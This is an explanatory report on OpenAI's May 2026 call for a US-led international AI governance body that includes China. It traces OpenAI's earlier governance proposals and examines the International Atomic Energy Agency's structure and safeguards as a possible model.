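# OpenAI's May 2026 call for a US-led global AI body that includes China

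## What OpenAI said in May 2026

On 13 May 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said it would support a US-led global body for governing artificial intelligence, with China as a member. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters this in Washington a few hours before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Lehane compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. He also suggested that Washington could start by linking the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models with similar offices abroad.

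### Models, labs and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier lab is a company that develops such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, so regulators often go by how much computation its training takes. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also defines frontier AI by scale, as the largest models yet that may also pose significant risks to national security. Training on that scale needs scarce chips and huge data centres, so Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Belfield concedes that the case for such international institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made the giant data centres unnecessary.

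An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes these institutes as technocratic and domestic. Each answers to its own government, so linking them would not by itself create an authority above them. The Commerce Department office Lehane had in mind is the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and an international network has connected some of these institutes since November 2024.

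### Four things an international body can do

"Global governance" is a broad term. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, listed eight functions that international bodies might perform, from safety research to control over chips and data. A shorter list is enough to discuss OpenAI's idea: setting standards, verifying compliance, sharing information and sharing technology.

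Setting standards means agreeing on how to do something, for instance how to test whether a model could help an attacker break into a power grid, and which results should cause alarm. A technical standard isn't binding until a law or contract requires it, so governments give up fairly little by joining in. Ho and colleagues warned that the technology may change faster than a committee can write standards.

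To verify compliance, outsiders check whether a party is doing what it agreed to do. In AI, they could use audits, model evaluations, certificates or licences. They would need access to models, company records or data centres, all of which companies guard as trade secrets and governments increasingly treat as strategic assets. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, although they thought rival powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

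Information sharing covers test methods, accident reports and warnings about newly discovered dangers. In its most ambitious form, it would produce a common scientific position on the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Because each member can choose what to share, rivals can begin without much trust, but they can also withhold the most important information.

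The most obvious reward for joining is access to technology, meaning models, chips or expertise. Belfield would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they complied with the international body's rules. But a model useful for medicine or software may also be useful to an attacker, which limits how freely anyone can share it.

One organisation can do several of these jobs. The IAEA's founding statute, published on the Dutch government's site Overheid.nl, lists supplying materials and equipment, exchanging scientific information and running safeguards as separate functions. Safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that detect any diversion of nuclear material. An organisation can also do one job without the others, so comparing the new body to the IAEA doesn't establish which functions it would copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature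 review, found authors borrowing standards, technical research, safeguards, cooperation and the promotion of safe use. Most of the analyses it covers also stress that AI differs profoundly from nuclear technology.

### The briefing in Washington

Lehane spoke on a Wednesday at OpenAI's Washington offices, in reply to a question about Trump's summit in Beijing. Trump had landed there earlier that day for the first state visit to China by an American leader in nine years. Maggie Eastland wrote the story for Bloomberg, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) is timestamped 9:36 pm UTC, late afternoon in Washington.

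The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the full text as *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* (2026), which quotes only two sentences from Lehane. He said that AI "transcends a lot of the prevailing or traditional trade type of issues". He also saw an opportunity to start building something global and to "have countries around the world, including China, potentially participate".

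The rest is Eastland's paraphrase. Eastland reports that Lehane said the United States could use its lead in AI to create a global governance mechanism that would make AI systems safer and more resilient. The organisation could resemble the IAEA, and one way to establish it would be to connect CAISI with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating. The description of a body led by the United States, with China as a member, is also Eastland's wording. The quoted phrase "potentially participate" could mean membership, but it could also mean taking part in joint tests or attending working groups without holding a seat.

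The summit's agenda helps explain the remark about trade. The two governments were due to discuss rare earths, Chinese purchases of American farm products and the war in Iran. AI was also on the agenda, partly because US companies, including OpenAI, complained that Chinese developers were using the outputs of American models to build cheaper rivals with fewer guardrails. Lehane was in effect asking Washington not to treat AI governance as another bargaining item, even though his own company's complaint was part of the negotiations.

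The timing was favourable in that others in Washington besides Lehane thought the United States and China had something to discuss. Anthropic's recent announcement that its Mythos model could pose a global cyber risk had unsettled White House policy on AI. Before the delegation left for Beijing, US officials said they would explore a regular channel with China for discussing AI, though this would be much more modest than an international organisation.

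In Eastland's paraphrase of the IAEA comparison, the agency sets global safety standards for nuclear energy to prevent weapons proliferation. This combines two separate functions. The IAEA's safety standards are guidance on preventing accidents and radiation harm, while its safeguards detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Without a direct quotation, it is unclear whether Lehane or Eastland combined them. The difference matters a great deal for AI, because an agency modelled on the safety standards would publish guidance, while one modelled on the safeguards would send inspectors to US and Chinese laboratories.

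### The call for compulsory testing

Lehane also said OpenAI wanted the United States to require government researchers to test the safety of the most advanced models in a classified setting.

Such testing already took place voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had reported on 5 May that CAISI had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, allowing the government to evaluate models before public release. On the same day, Rozen's *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said* (2026) reported a LinkedIn post by Lehane saying that OpenAI had given the government early access to GPT-5.5 for that purpose. OpenAI was asking Washington to require something the company already did by agreement. A rule would add little burden for the company and would also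 bind competitors that might prefer not to take part. Bloomberg noted in the same story that the Trump administration's planned executive order on AI and cybersecurity instead emphasised voluntary review.

"Compulsory" also had a limited meaning. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, proposed mandatory evaluation by CAISI before the release of the most capable models, but let developers decide whether to release them.

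The blueprint argues for government testers on the grounds that they have classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. These are good reasons for domestic testing, but they are difficult to reconcile with the global half of Lehane's answer, because an evaluation that draws on American secrets is hard to share with a foreign institute, especially a Chinese one. CAISI could perhaps keep the classified tests to itself and exchange only general methods with its partners, but the global body would then be able to verify very little.

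### What Lehane left open

Lehane was answering a question, not presenting a published plan. Bloomberg did not report any powers, voting rules, source of funding or terms of membership for the proposed body.

Each of those gaps could change what the idea means in practice. American leadership might mean that the US convenes the first meeting, hosts the secretariat, or holds a veto. China could probably accept a US-convened meeting more easily than a US veto. Membership might require China to open its models to foreign testers, or only to send delegates. Bloomberg did not report Lehane saying what China would get in return, such as looser US export controls on advanced chips.

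OpenAI gave little detail on the four functions, and none on sharing technology. The IAEA comparison suggests standards and perhaps verification, though Bloomberg reported nothing about inspections or penalties. Linking the institutes would most naturally start with shared information and common test methods.

Belfield's more detailed proposal also builds an "IAEA for AI" out of the institutes' network, in five phases. The institutes run their first evaluations of frontier models, then develop the network, then draw up safeguards through a series of international summits, then start to monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. Belfield expects building such institutions to take years or decades. Lehane's suggestion corresponds roughly to the second phase, and the IAEA comparison to the fourth and fifth. Getting from the second phase to the later ones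 is the difficult part, and Bloomberg reported nothing from Lehane about how to do it.

Lehane said that, in Washington, OpenAI had already floated the idea of linking AI safety institutes. The Star's text of the Bloomberg story contains no similar statement about Chinese membership, though OpenAI may have raised that privately too. On the published evidence, OpenAI had lobbied for a network and, when a reporter brought up the summit, said that China could join. Eastland thought it unclear whether the administration would welcome global guidelines that included China, because White House officials had earlier rejected worldwide governance of AI. The White House did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

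Over the following weeks, OpenAI's written statements emphasized democracies. On 26 May, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of Congress about computing power for national security and said the company was committed to helping democratic nations keep a "durable advantage" in AI. In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks democratic nations to develop compatible safety frameworks and trusted channels for information. It presents the network of AI safety institutes as a possible foundation for coordinated action and calls for stronger export controls. These documents do not rule out a Chinese seat, but they suggest that the company's settled priority was an American-led group of friendly states, with China's place in it undecided.

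### How the story grew

Press coverage of the proposal leads back to Eastland's story. Claims Journal, an American insurance publication, ran the same text as The Star under the title *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* credits Bloomberg for Lehane's remarks and mentions requests for comment to OpenAI and the White House, but gives no separate account of the briefing. These articles confirm the wording of Eastland's story but are not independent evidence of what Lehane said.

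Bloomberg calls Lehane vice president of global affairs, but he signed the May letter as chief global affairs officer. A promotion does not explain the difference, because Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) had already called him chief global affairs officer three weeks before the briefing.

Other outlets added details. On 14 May the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune published *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which attributed to Bloomberg a "formal multilateral framework" of leading governments. It also listed the body's reported tasks: safety benchmarks, information about vulnerabilities and coordinated policy on high-risk uses. These are sensible guesses at what such a body might do, but Eastland's story contains no such list.

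*OpenAI advocates for AI governance body globally* (2026), a Cryptopolitan news article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, turned the idea into a "global regulator" that the United States and China would build together. States founded the IAEA by treaty, but the article presented it as a case of countries joining their nuclear regulators into one body. This mistake makes linking institutes look like the way the IAEA came about.

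The Express Tribune's *AI meets geopolitics* (2026), dated 31 May, again cited Bloomberg, this time for a proposed US-led body with China as a "co-equal stakeholder". Bloomberg had reported no offer of equal status, and this version made the proposal sound considerably more generous to China than anything Lehane is on record as saying.

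## OpenAI's earlier proposals, 2023 to February 2026

OpenAI had already publicly made most of the suggestions that Lehane made in May 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, cited the IAEA as a precedent in 2023. By July 2024 he had also suggested linking the AI safety institutes and keeping up a dialogue with China. Lehane's new proposal was that China join a body led by the United States. OpenAI had spent much of 2025 urging the White House to win a contest with the Chinese Communist Party, so the company's views may not have been settled.

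### Licences and inspectors, 2023

Altman raised the IAEA on 16 May 2023, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI. Senator Dick Durbin had noted that an American agency would have no power over AI from abroad, and asked how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly. Gary Marcus, a professor testifying alongside Altman, wanted the United States to lead an organisation that involved the whole world. Altman agreed, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he said that "the US should lead here and do things first", but that only something global would be effective. He admitted that this sounded naive, and cited the IAEA as a precedent.

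Altman thought his proposal could work because few companies made chips good enough to train the best models, and the US government had power over those companies. He thought the United States could therefore set standards that other countries would need to follow. This leverage lasts only as long as other countries depend on chips that the US government can withhold.

Senator Lindsey Graham then told Altman that nobody would get this right without doing something about China. Altman replied that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some standard or set of controls had global effect. An American rule that foreign developers had to follow to buy chips would have met that condition, whether or not China had a seat on any governing body.

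Altman wanted much firmer rules for the United States itself. He agreed with Graham that an agency should license AI models and be able to revoke licences. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He asked policymakers to consider how to apply licensing worldwide and to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms". He also wrote that AI had to develop with democratic values in mind and that OpenAI would help maintain American leadership, two themes that OpenAI later stressed much more.

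Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published its most ambitious plan, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It deals with future systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The three thought the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for such systems. This international authority would inspect the systems, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely developers deployed them and set security requirements.

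The authority's powers would apply to any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. OpenAI did not give a figure for the threshold or explain who would decide that a project had passed it. It suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make the scheme enforceable, presumably because the largest training runs are hard to hide.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up one large project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year, with the new organisation backing the limit. They expected companies to adopt parts of the regime voluntarily first, and individual countries to enforce it later.

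The post names no leading country and does not mention China. But a rule for "any effort" above the threshold would cover Chinese and American laboratories alike, and inspectors would need access to both. No other OpenAI proposal before 2026 came as close to the nuclear agency's inspections.

The proposal would also have placed very little burden on OpenAI in 2023, because the authority would have had nothing to inspect. OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits, and it judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies.

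On 10 June 2023 Altman spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese research institute. Zheng reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China*, that Altman wanted China to play a key role in shaping the guardrails for powerful AI. "The stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", he told the audience. He argued mainly on scientific grounds, saying that nobody yet knew how to solve alignment, the problem of making advanced AI act as people intend, and that China had some of the best researchers.

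The setting suited that argument. According to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, about a dozen prominent figures from the United States and Britain took part, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and local speakers came from companies such as Baidu and Huawei. Altman invited China to share in research and rule-making, a vaguer offer than a seat in an agency with inspectors.

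### A coalition of democracies, 2024

On 25 July 2024 the Washington Post published an article by Altman, "Who will control the future of AI?" He described two possible futures: one in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI, and one in which authoritarian governments use it to strengthen their own power. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, quotes him as saying "there is no third option". Altman named Russia and China as the governments with ambitions to lead.

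Altman called for a US-led global coalition with four tasks, which Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) lists as protecting models from theft, building data centres and power plants, setting clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and developing new forms of global governance. For global governance, he again suggested something akin to the IAEA. He also offered a second model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the US government established in 1998 and which coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN has no inspectors, so citing it alongside the IAEA left it unclear whether Altman still wanted an authority that could send inspectors into laboratories.

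The passage on governance also contained the two other parts of Lehane's later answer. Altman wrote that setting norms for AI would require the United States to engage and maintain a dialogue with China. As one option, he suggested linking the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were building. He combined this with an investment fund that countries following democratic rules for AI could draw on to expand their computing capacity. The press summaries omitted these points. Axios' extract goes straight from the IAEA to ICANN, and Ma mentions only ICANN.

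By May 2026, the main parts of Lehane's idea were nearly two years old. But in his 2024 article, Altman had treated China as a power for the coalition to talk to and stay ahead of, and the fund was for countries that accepted democratic rules. He also set no threshold for the coalition's authority. The article focused on who should lead in AI and gave much less prominence to the danger from the most powerful systems, which had been the justification for inspections the year before.

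GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* connected the article to the presidential election. Kamala Harris had just entered the race, which had become a toss-up, and Altman could no longer count on a hands-off Republican administration in January. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion" to attract government support. The election may explain why Altman published that summer, but it is a weaker explanation for his choice of a democratic coalition as the theme, since he told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever won.

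### The contest with the Chinese Communist Party, 2025

After Donald Trump's return to office, international oversight almost disappeared from OpenAI's policy papers. *AI in America*, its Economic Blueprint of January 2025, called for Washington to support safety standards and ensure that other nations and international bodies respected them "on behalf of the US private sector". The United States would write the standards, and no new organisation would be needed to spread them abroad.

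OpenAI made its strongest statement on 13 March 2025, in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing an AI action plan. Lehane (2025) opened with a line from Trump's executive order on "America's global dominance". He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and he wanted American-led democratic AI to prevail over its authoritarian rival. He cited R1, a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

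Lehane's plan adapted an existing US rule on chip exports to sort countries into three tiers. The first tier was for countries that committed to democratic principles for AI, and the second was for countries with a record of letting restricted chips leak to China or its partners. The third was for China and a small group of aligned states, which would be "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems". OpenAI also wanted coordinated bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips. Its potential market was "the entire world less the PRC and its few allies".

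The submission proposed a "Compact for AI" among American allies and partners. Members would get easier access to capital and supply chains, and would agree on common standards to protect data centres. Over time the compact could grow into a global network that competed with China's infrastructure alliances. Its main purpose was to build AI, and it included nothing like the inspections OpenAI had proposed in 2023.

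The domestic plan had also dropped compulsion. In March 2025 Lehane proposed a single "front door" to the federal government in the Commerce Department, perhaps by "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Companies could have their models tested at secure federal sites "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get classified information about threats, as well as protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. The office's foreign work would have included checking other countries' models for back doors. A year later, Lehane wanted to put recognisably the same office at the centre of a global network.

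Altman made a similar argument in person in May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that staying ahead would require "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023, and the introduction to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing also noted a marked change of posture. In June, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) warned European readers about China's "autocratic version of AI" and recommended that the United States and Europe build AI together, as they had built the world's financial system.

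In a letter of 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, the head of the same White House office, Lehane (2025) asked the government to encourage CAISI to "guard against burdensome international regulations". CAISI would do this by coordinating US representation in international standards bodies and advising US companies on how to take part. The request is one item in an eleven-page letter mostly about energy, manufacturing and workers. Still, it gives CAISI the job of resisting some international regulation, which is hard to reconcile with making it the starting point for a global regulator.

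### Back to the IAEA, November 2025 to April 2026

Ten days after that letter, on 6 November, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which again discussed coordination between governments. It describes two ways in which AI might develop. If AI spreads like earlier technologies, ordinary policy should be enough, and OpenAI wanted minimal extra regulation of systems roughly as capable as existing ones. If superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, ordinary regulation might achieve little.

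In the second case, OpenAI expected to work closely with the executive branch and with "related agencies of multiple countries (such as the various safety institutes)". The agencies would coordinate on preventing the use of AI for bioterrorism and on the consequences of AI that improves itself. OpenAI proposed no new organisation and gave no country the lead. The post does not mention China or set a measurable threshold like the one in the 2023 plan. Coordination depends instead on a judgement that the faster kind of progress has begun. OpenAI also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approached self-improving systems, an idea similar to the limit on annual progress it had suggested in 2023.

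Altman raised the IAEA comparison again on 19 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said that the world "may need something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and that it should be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. In Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he names no country to lead the body and does not define when it would act. The requirement for speed was new. An agency that waits for governments to negotiate each rule would be too slow, so Altman was implying that the body would need either standing powers or a permanent technical staff, but he did not say which.

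He also told the summit that centralising the technology "in one company or country could lead to ruin". The warning was unusual for OpenAI, which a year earlier had asked Washington to secure American dominance, and the emphasis had clearly changed. India was a natural place to give it, since the country was hosting an international summit and, by Altman's figures, had as many as 100 million weekly OpenAI users. Altman didn't say that American leadership would be a form of centralisation, and he could consistently have wanted the United States to lead while others shared the technology.

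On 6 April, five weeks before the briefing at which Lehane added China to the company's ideas, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, described the paper as 13 pages on everything from taxes to the length of the working day. It included a stronger CAISI and a global network of AI institutes with shared protocols, according to Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*. OpenAI called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

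### Consistent or changing?

The seven main statements differ most on China and on the body's powers:

| Statement | Who leads | China | What the body could do | What triggers its authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | United States, acting first | Left open | Set international standards, with chips as leverage | Not specified internationally; a capability threshold for US licences |
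| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | Not specified | Covered by implication | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment | Capability or computing power |
| Beijing address, June 2023 | Not specified | A key role in shaping rules | Left open | Left open |
| Washington Post article, July 2024 | United States, with allies | Dialogue from outside the coalition | Set norms, perhaps fund computing capacity | None |
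| White House submission, March 2025 | United States | Excluded | Share security standards, capital and supply chains | None |
| *AI progress and recommendations*, November 2025 | Not specified | Not mentioned | Coordinate national agencies | Very fast progress towards superintelligence |
| New Delhi speech, February 2026 | Not specified | Not mentioned | Coordinate and respond rapidly | Left open |

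Perhaps OpenAI held one view all along and gave each audience the part it most wanted to hear. The best evidence is how close together some of the statements were. In 2023, Altman called for American leadership before the Senate, and 25 days later he told an audience in Beijing that China should play a key role. His audience had changed completely, but US politics and the competition between companies had changed little. The two appeals are also compatible, because the United States could lead a body whose rules China helped to write. In 2025, Lehane's complaint to the White House about international regulations and OpenAI's public post about international coordination were ten days apart.

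OpenAI could defend even Lehane's October letter and the November post as consistent. It had said since 2023 that existing AI should face light regulation and that superintelligence would need much more. The letter dealt with companies' present burdens, and the post concerned future systems. Altman's timetable had also shortened. In 2023 he and his co-authors thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years; in New Delhi he thought early superintelligence could be only a couple of years away. Someone who had always wanted an international authority for superintelligence would naturally talk about it more as superintelligence seemed closer.

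Differences in audience don't fully explain the change, however. Sam Altman welcomed a licensing agency when he testified before the Senate in 2023, but in 2025 he warned senators against regulation that slowed companies down. The comparison is imperfect because the committees were different and the second hearing was about competitiveness, but OpenAI's written proposals also moved from licensing above a capability threshold to purely voluntary testing. Models became much more capable in those two years, so if OpenAI had simply been applying its threshold, it should have been asking for more regulation by 2025.

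That supports the other explanation, that the company's position changed with American politics and the state of competition. Lehane came close to saying so in March 2025, when he quoted Trump's order and pointed to DeepSeek. OpenAI made the case against China to Europeans as well as to the White House, which suggests the company was not only tailoring its message to the new administration.

The dates don't fit this explanation perfectly either. Altman called for a democratic coalition in July 2024, months before Trump won the election and DeepSeek released R1. Trump was president when Altman revived the IAEA comparison in February 2026, and White House officials rejected worldwide governance of AI, so OpenAI was not only following Washington.

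OpenAI appears to have held steadily to the view that superintelligence would need coordination between governments. The terms it proposed changed, most clearly when it reversed its position on compulsory oversight. Whether its position on China changed is harder to judge. The United States could keep its models and chips from China and still agree on safety rules with it, as it did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. But in March 2025 Lehane proposed only the restrictions, and his compact was designed to compete with China. Little in OpenAI's papers that year suggested that it would later propose including China.

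Salvaggio doubts that OpenAI's public proposals reliably show what the company wants. He points to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols for frontier models. Altman had recommended similar measures to Congress, yet OpenAI opposed the bill and, by Salvaggio's account, lobbied the governor to veto it. Salvaggio allows that the company may have objected to a single state regulating the technology. Lehane's two submissions in 2025 fit that interpretation, because he asked in both for federal protection from state laws. But in neither did he ask Congress to replace those laws with compulsory federal tests, which he first called for at the briefing in May 2026.

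## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model

OpenAI executives have cited the IAEA as a model since 2023. Lehane gave few details in May 2026, and most of them came from this comparison. The agency is an appealing model because it has 182 member states, including the United States and China, and sends inspectors to nuclear plants around the world. But its inspectors do far less in countries with nuclear weapons, and the closest AI counterparts of those countries are the United States and China.

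### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb. It would license and inspect all other nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The commission stopped working in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders outlined an authority for superintelligence that could restrict what developers deployed, a power closer to those in Baruch's plan than to the IAEA's.

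In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more limited plan, an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The United States at first wanted the agency to take custody of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. By late 1954 it was clear that the Soviet Union would refuse unless disarmament came first, so the negotiators settled for an agency that could arrange nuclear supplies and check how recipients used them.

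In April 1956, a working-level meeting in Washington adopted a draft statute, which is preserved in the National Security Archive's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956). In October, 81 nations unanimously approved the final text, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). The agency officially came into being on 29 July 1957, when Eisenhower ratified the statute, according to the IAEA's *History*.

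At first the IAEA mostly checked projects that it had helped or that governments had asked it to check. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave it a much larger job. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, the nuclear-weapon states promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty sets the commitments and the agency verifies them, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025). Lehane's comparison included the agency but not the treaty, although inspectors need rules to check compliance against.

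Belfield is encouraged that safeguards began modestly. The first guidelines, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and an AI agency could likewise take on more work over time. However, 22 years passed between Baruch's proposal and the NPT. Altman said in February 2026 that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away. If he is right, an AI agency would have to grow faster than the IAEA did.

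### Who runs the agency

The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the decisions, and a General Conference of all member states meets once a year. Under the statute, the outgoing Board gives seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced member in any region that those ten leave out. The General Conference elects the rest. Each member of either body has one vote there, and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds in both bodies. The Board appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval, and the staff may not take instructions from any government.

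The United States proposed the agency, hosted talks on its statute and still holds the official copy. But the agency could have started without the United States, because the statute required 18 ratifications, including any three from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

Washington's main source of influence over the IAEA is money. The agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed contributions of about €439 million for 2026, and the United States has the highest base rate, 25%. Other funds bring the agency's total resources for the year to €759 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. A large contributor can threaten to withhold money, but a member that falls two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote.

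An AI agency with the same rules would almost certainly give both the United States and China permanent influence, because it would reserve seats for the most technically advanced members. Neither country would control it. The IAEA is a good precedent if Lehane meant that Washington would convene the founding talks and pay a large share of the costs, but a poor one if he meant that Washington would decide what the agency did.

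### China's voluntary safeguards

The People's Republic of China joined the IAEA in 1984, twenty years after its first nuclear test. It signed a safeguards agreement in 1988 and joined the NPT in 1992. The treaty recognises only China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept safeguards.

A country without nuclear weapons must put all its nuclear material under safeguards. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including China, have instead made what the IAEA calls voluntary offer agreements. China offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA selects some of them for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that these agreements cover only "selected facilities" and that the five states can withdraw material from them.

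The resulting coverage is small. According to a Japan Atomic Energy Agency summary of the IAEA's findings for 2024, the five nuclear-weapon states had ten selected facilities between them. That year the IAEA did verification work at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide.

Countries without nuclear weapons have long objected to this inequality, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls structural domination. In an AI agency, the inequality would be a practical problem as well as an injustice. The nuclear system exists mainly to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, so it can do much of its job without inspecting the countries that already have them, but an AI agency would exist largely to check the countries with the most advanced developers. If the United States and China joined on the terms they have with the IAEA, each could offer a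 few data centres for inspection and train its most dangerous models elsewhere.

### Safety standards are not safeguards

The IAEA's safety standards bind its own operations and the projects it assists, but they apply to a country's other nuclear work only if the country asks. Reactor safety is also separate from weapons control, since an operator could follow every safety standard and still divert plutonium to a weapons programme.

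Bloomberg's story blurred the distinction between safety standards and safeguards. For AI, a safety standard might be a shared test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, or a common form for reporting accidents. A safeguard would be a check that nobody had trained a large model without declaring it. Developers can adopt a standard individually, without letting inspectors in. Safeguards are meant to work even if a government is lying, so outside inspectors need the right to enter sites. Safeguards are also expensive, accounting for €172 million, or 39%, of the contributions that the IAEA proposed for 2026.

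### How safeguards work

In a country without nuclear weapons, safeguards start when the government declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and gives it the design of each plant. The operators then keep accounts much as a warehouse does, recording the opening stock, what arrives, what leaves and what remains at the end.

Inspectors compare these records with the material itself. They count and weigh containers, take samples and measure radiation. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record whether anyone has moved it. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and it saves inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. Inspectors also have to notice a problem quickly. An IAEA (2025) report on Iran gives one month as the goal for detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed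 for a bomb.

Accounts can only cover what a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. Where the protocol is in force, the agency can try to reach its strongest finding, that it has seen no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity. In June 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, said 75 countries had that finding. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63. After almost three decades with the protocol, the agency still takes much longer to rule out hidden activity than to check a declared stock.

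When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the country to remedy the violation and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA can cut off its assistance, ask for the return of materials it supplied and suspend a persistent violator from membership. Only the Security Council can impose binding UN sanctions, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

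The last steps can be slow, as they have been with Iran. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, over concerns that had gone unanswered for more than six years. The Board put off reporting the breach to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course. It still had not reported the breach on 10 June 2026, when four Western governments made a joint statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

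The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in the month of the Board's finding, and Iran has kept inspectors out of those sites since. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that the agency had been unable to keep track of Iran's stock for a year and a half.

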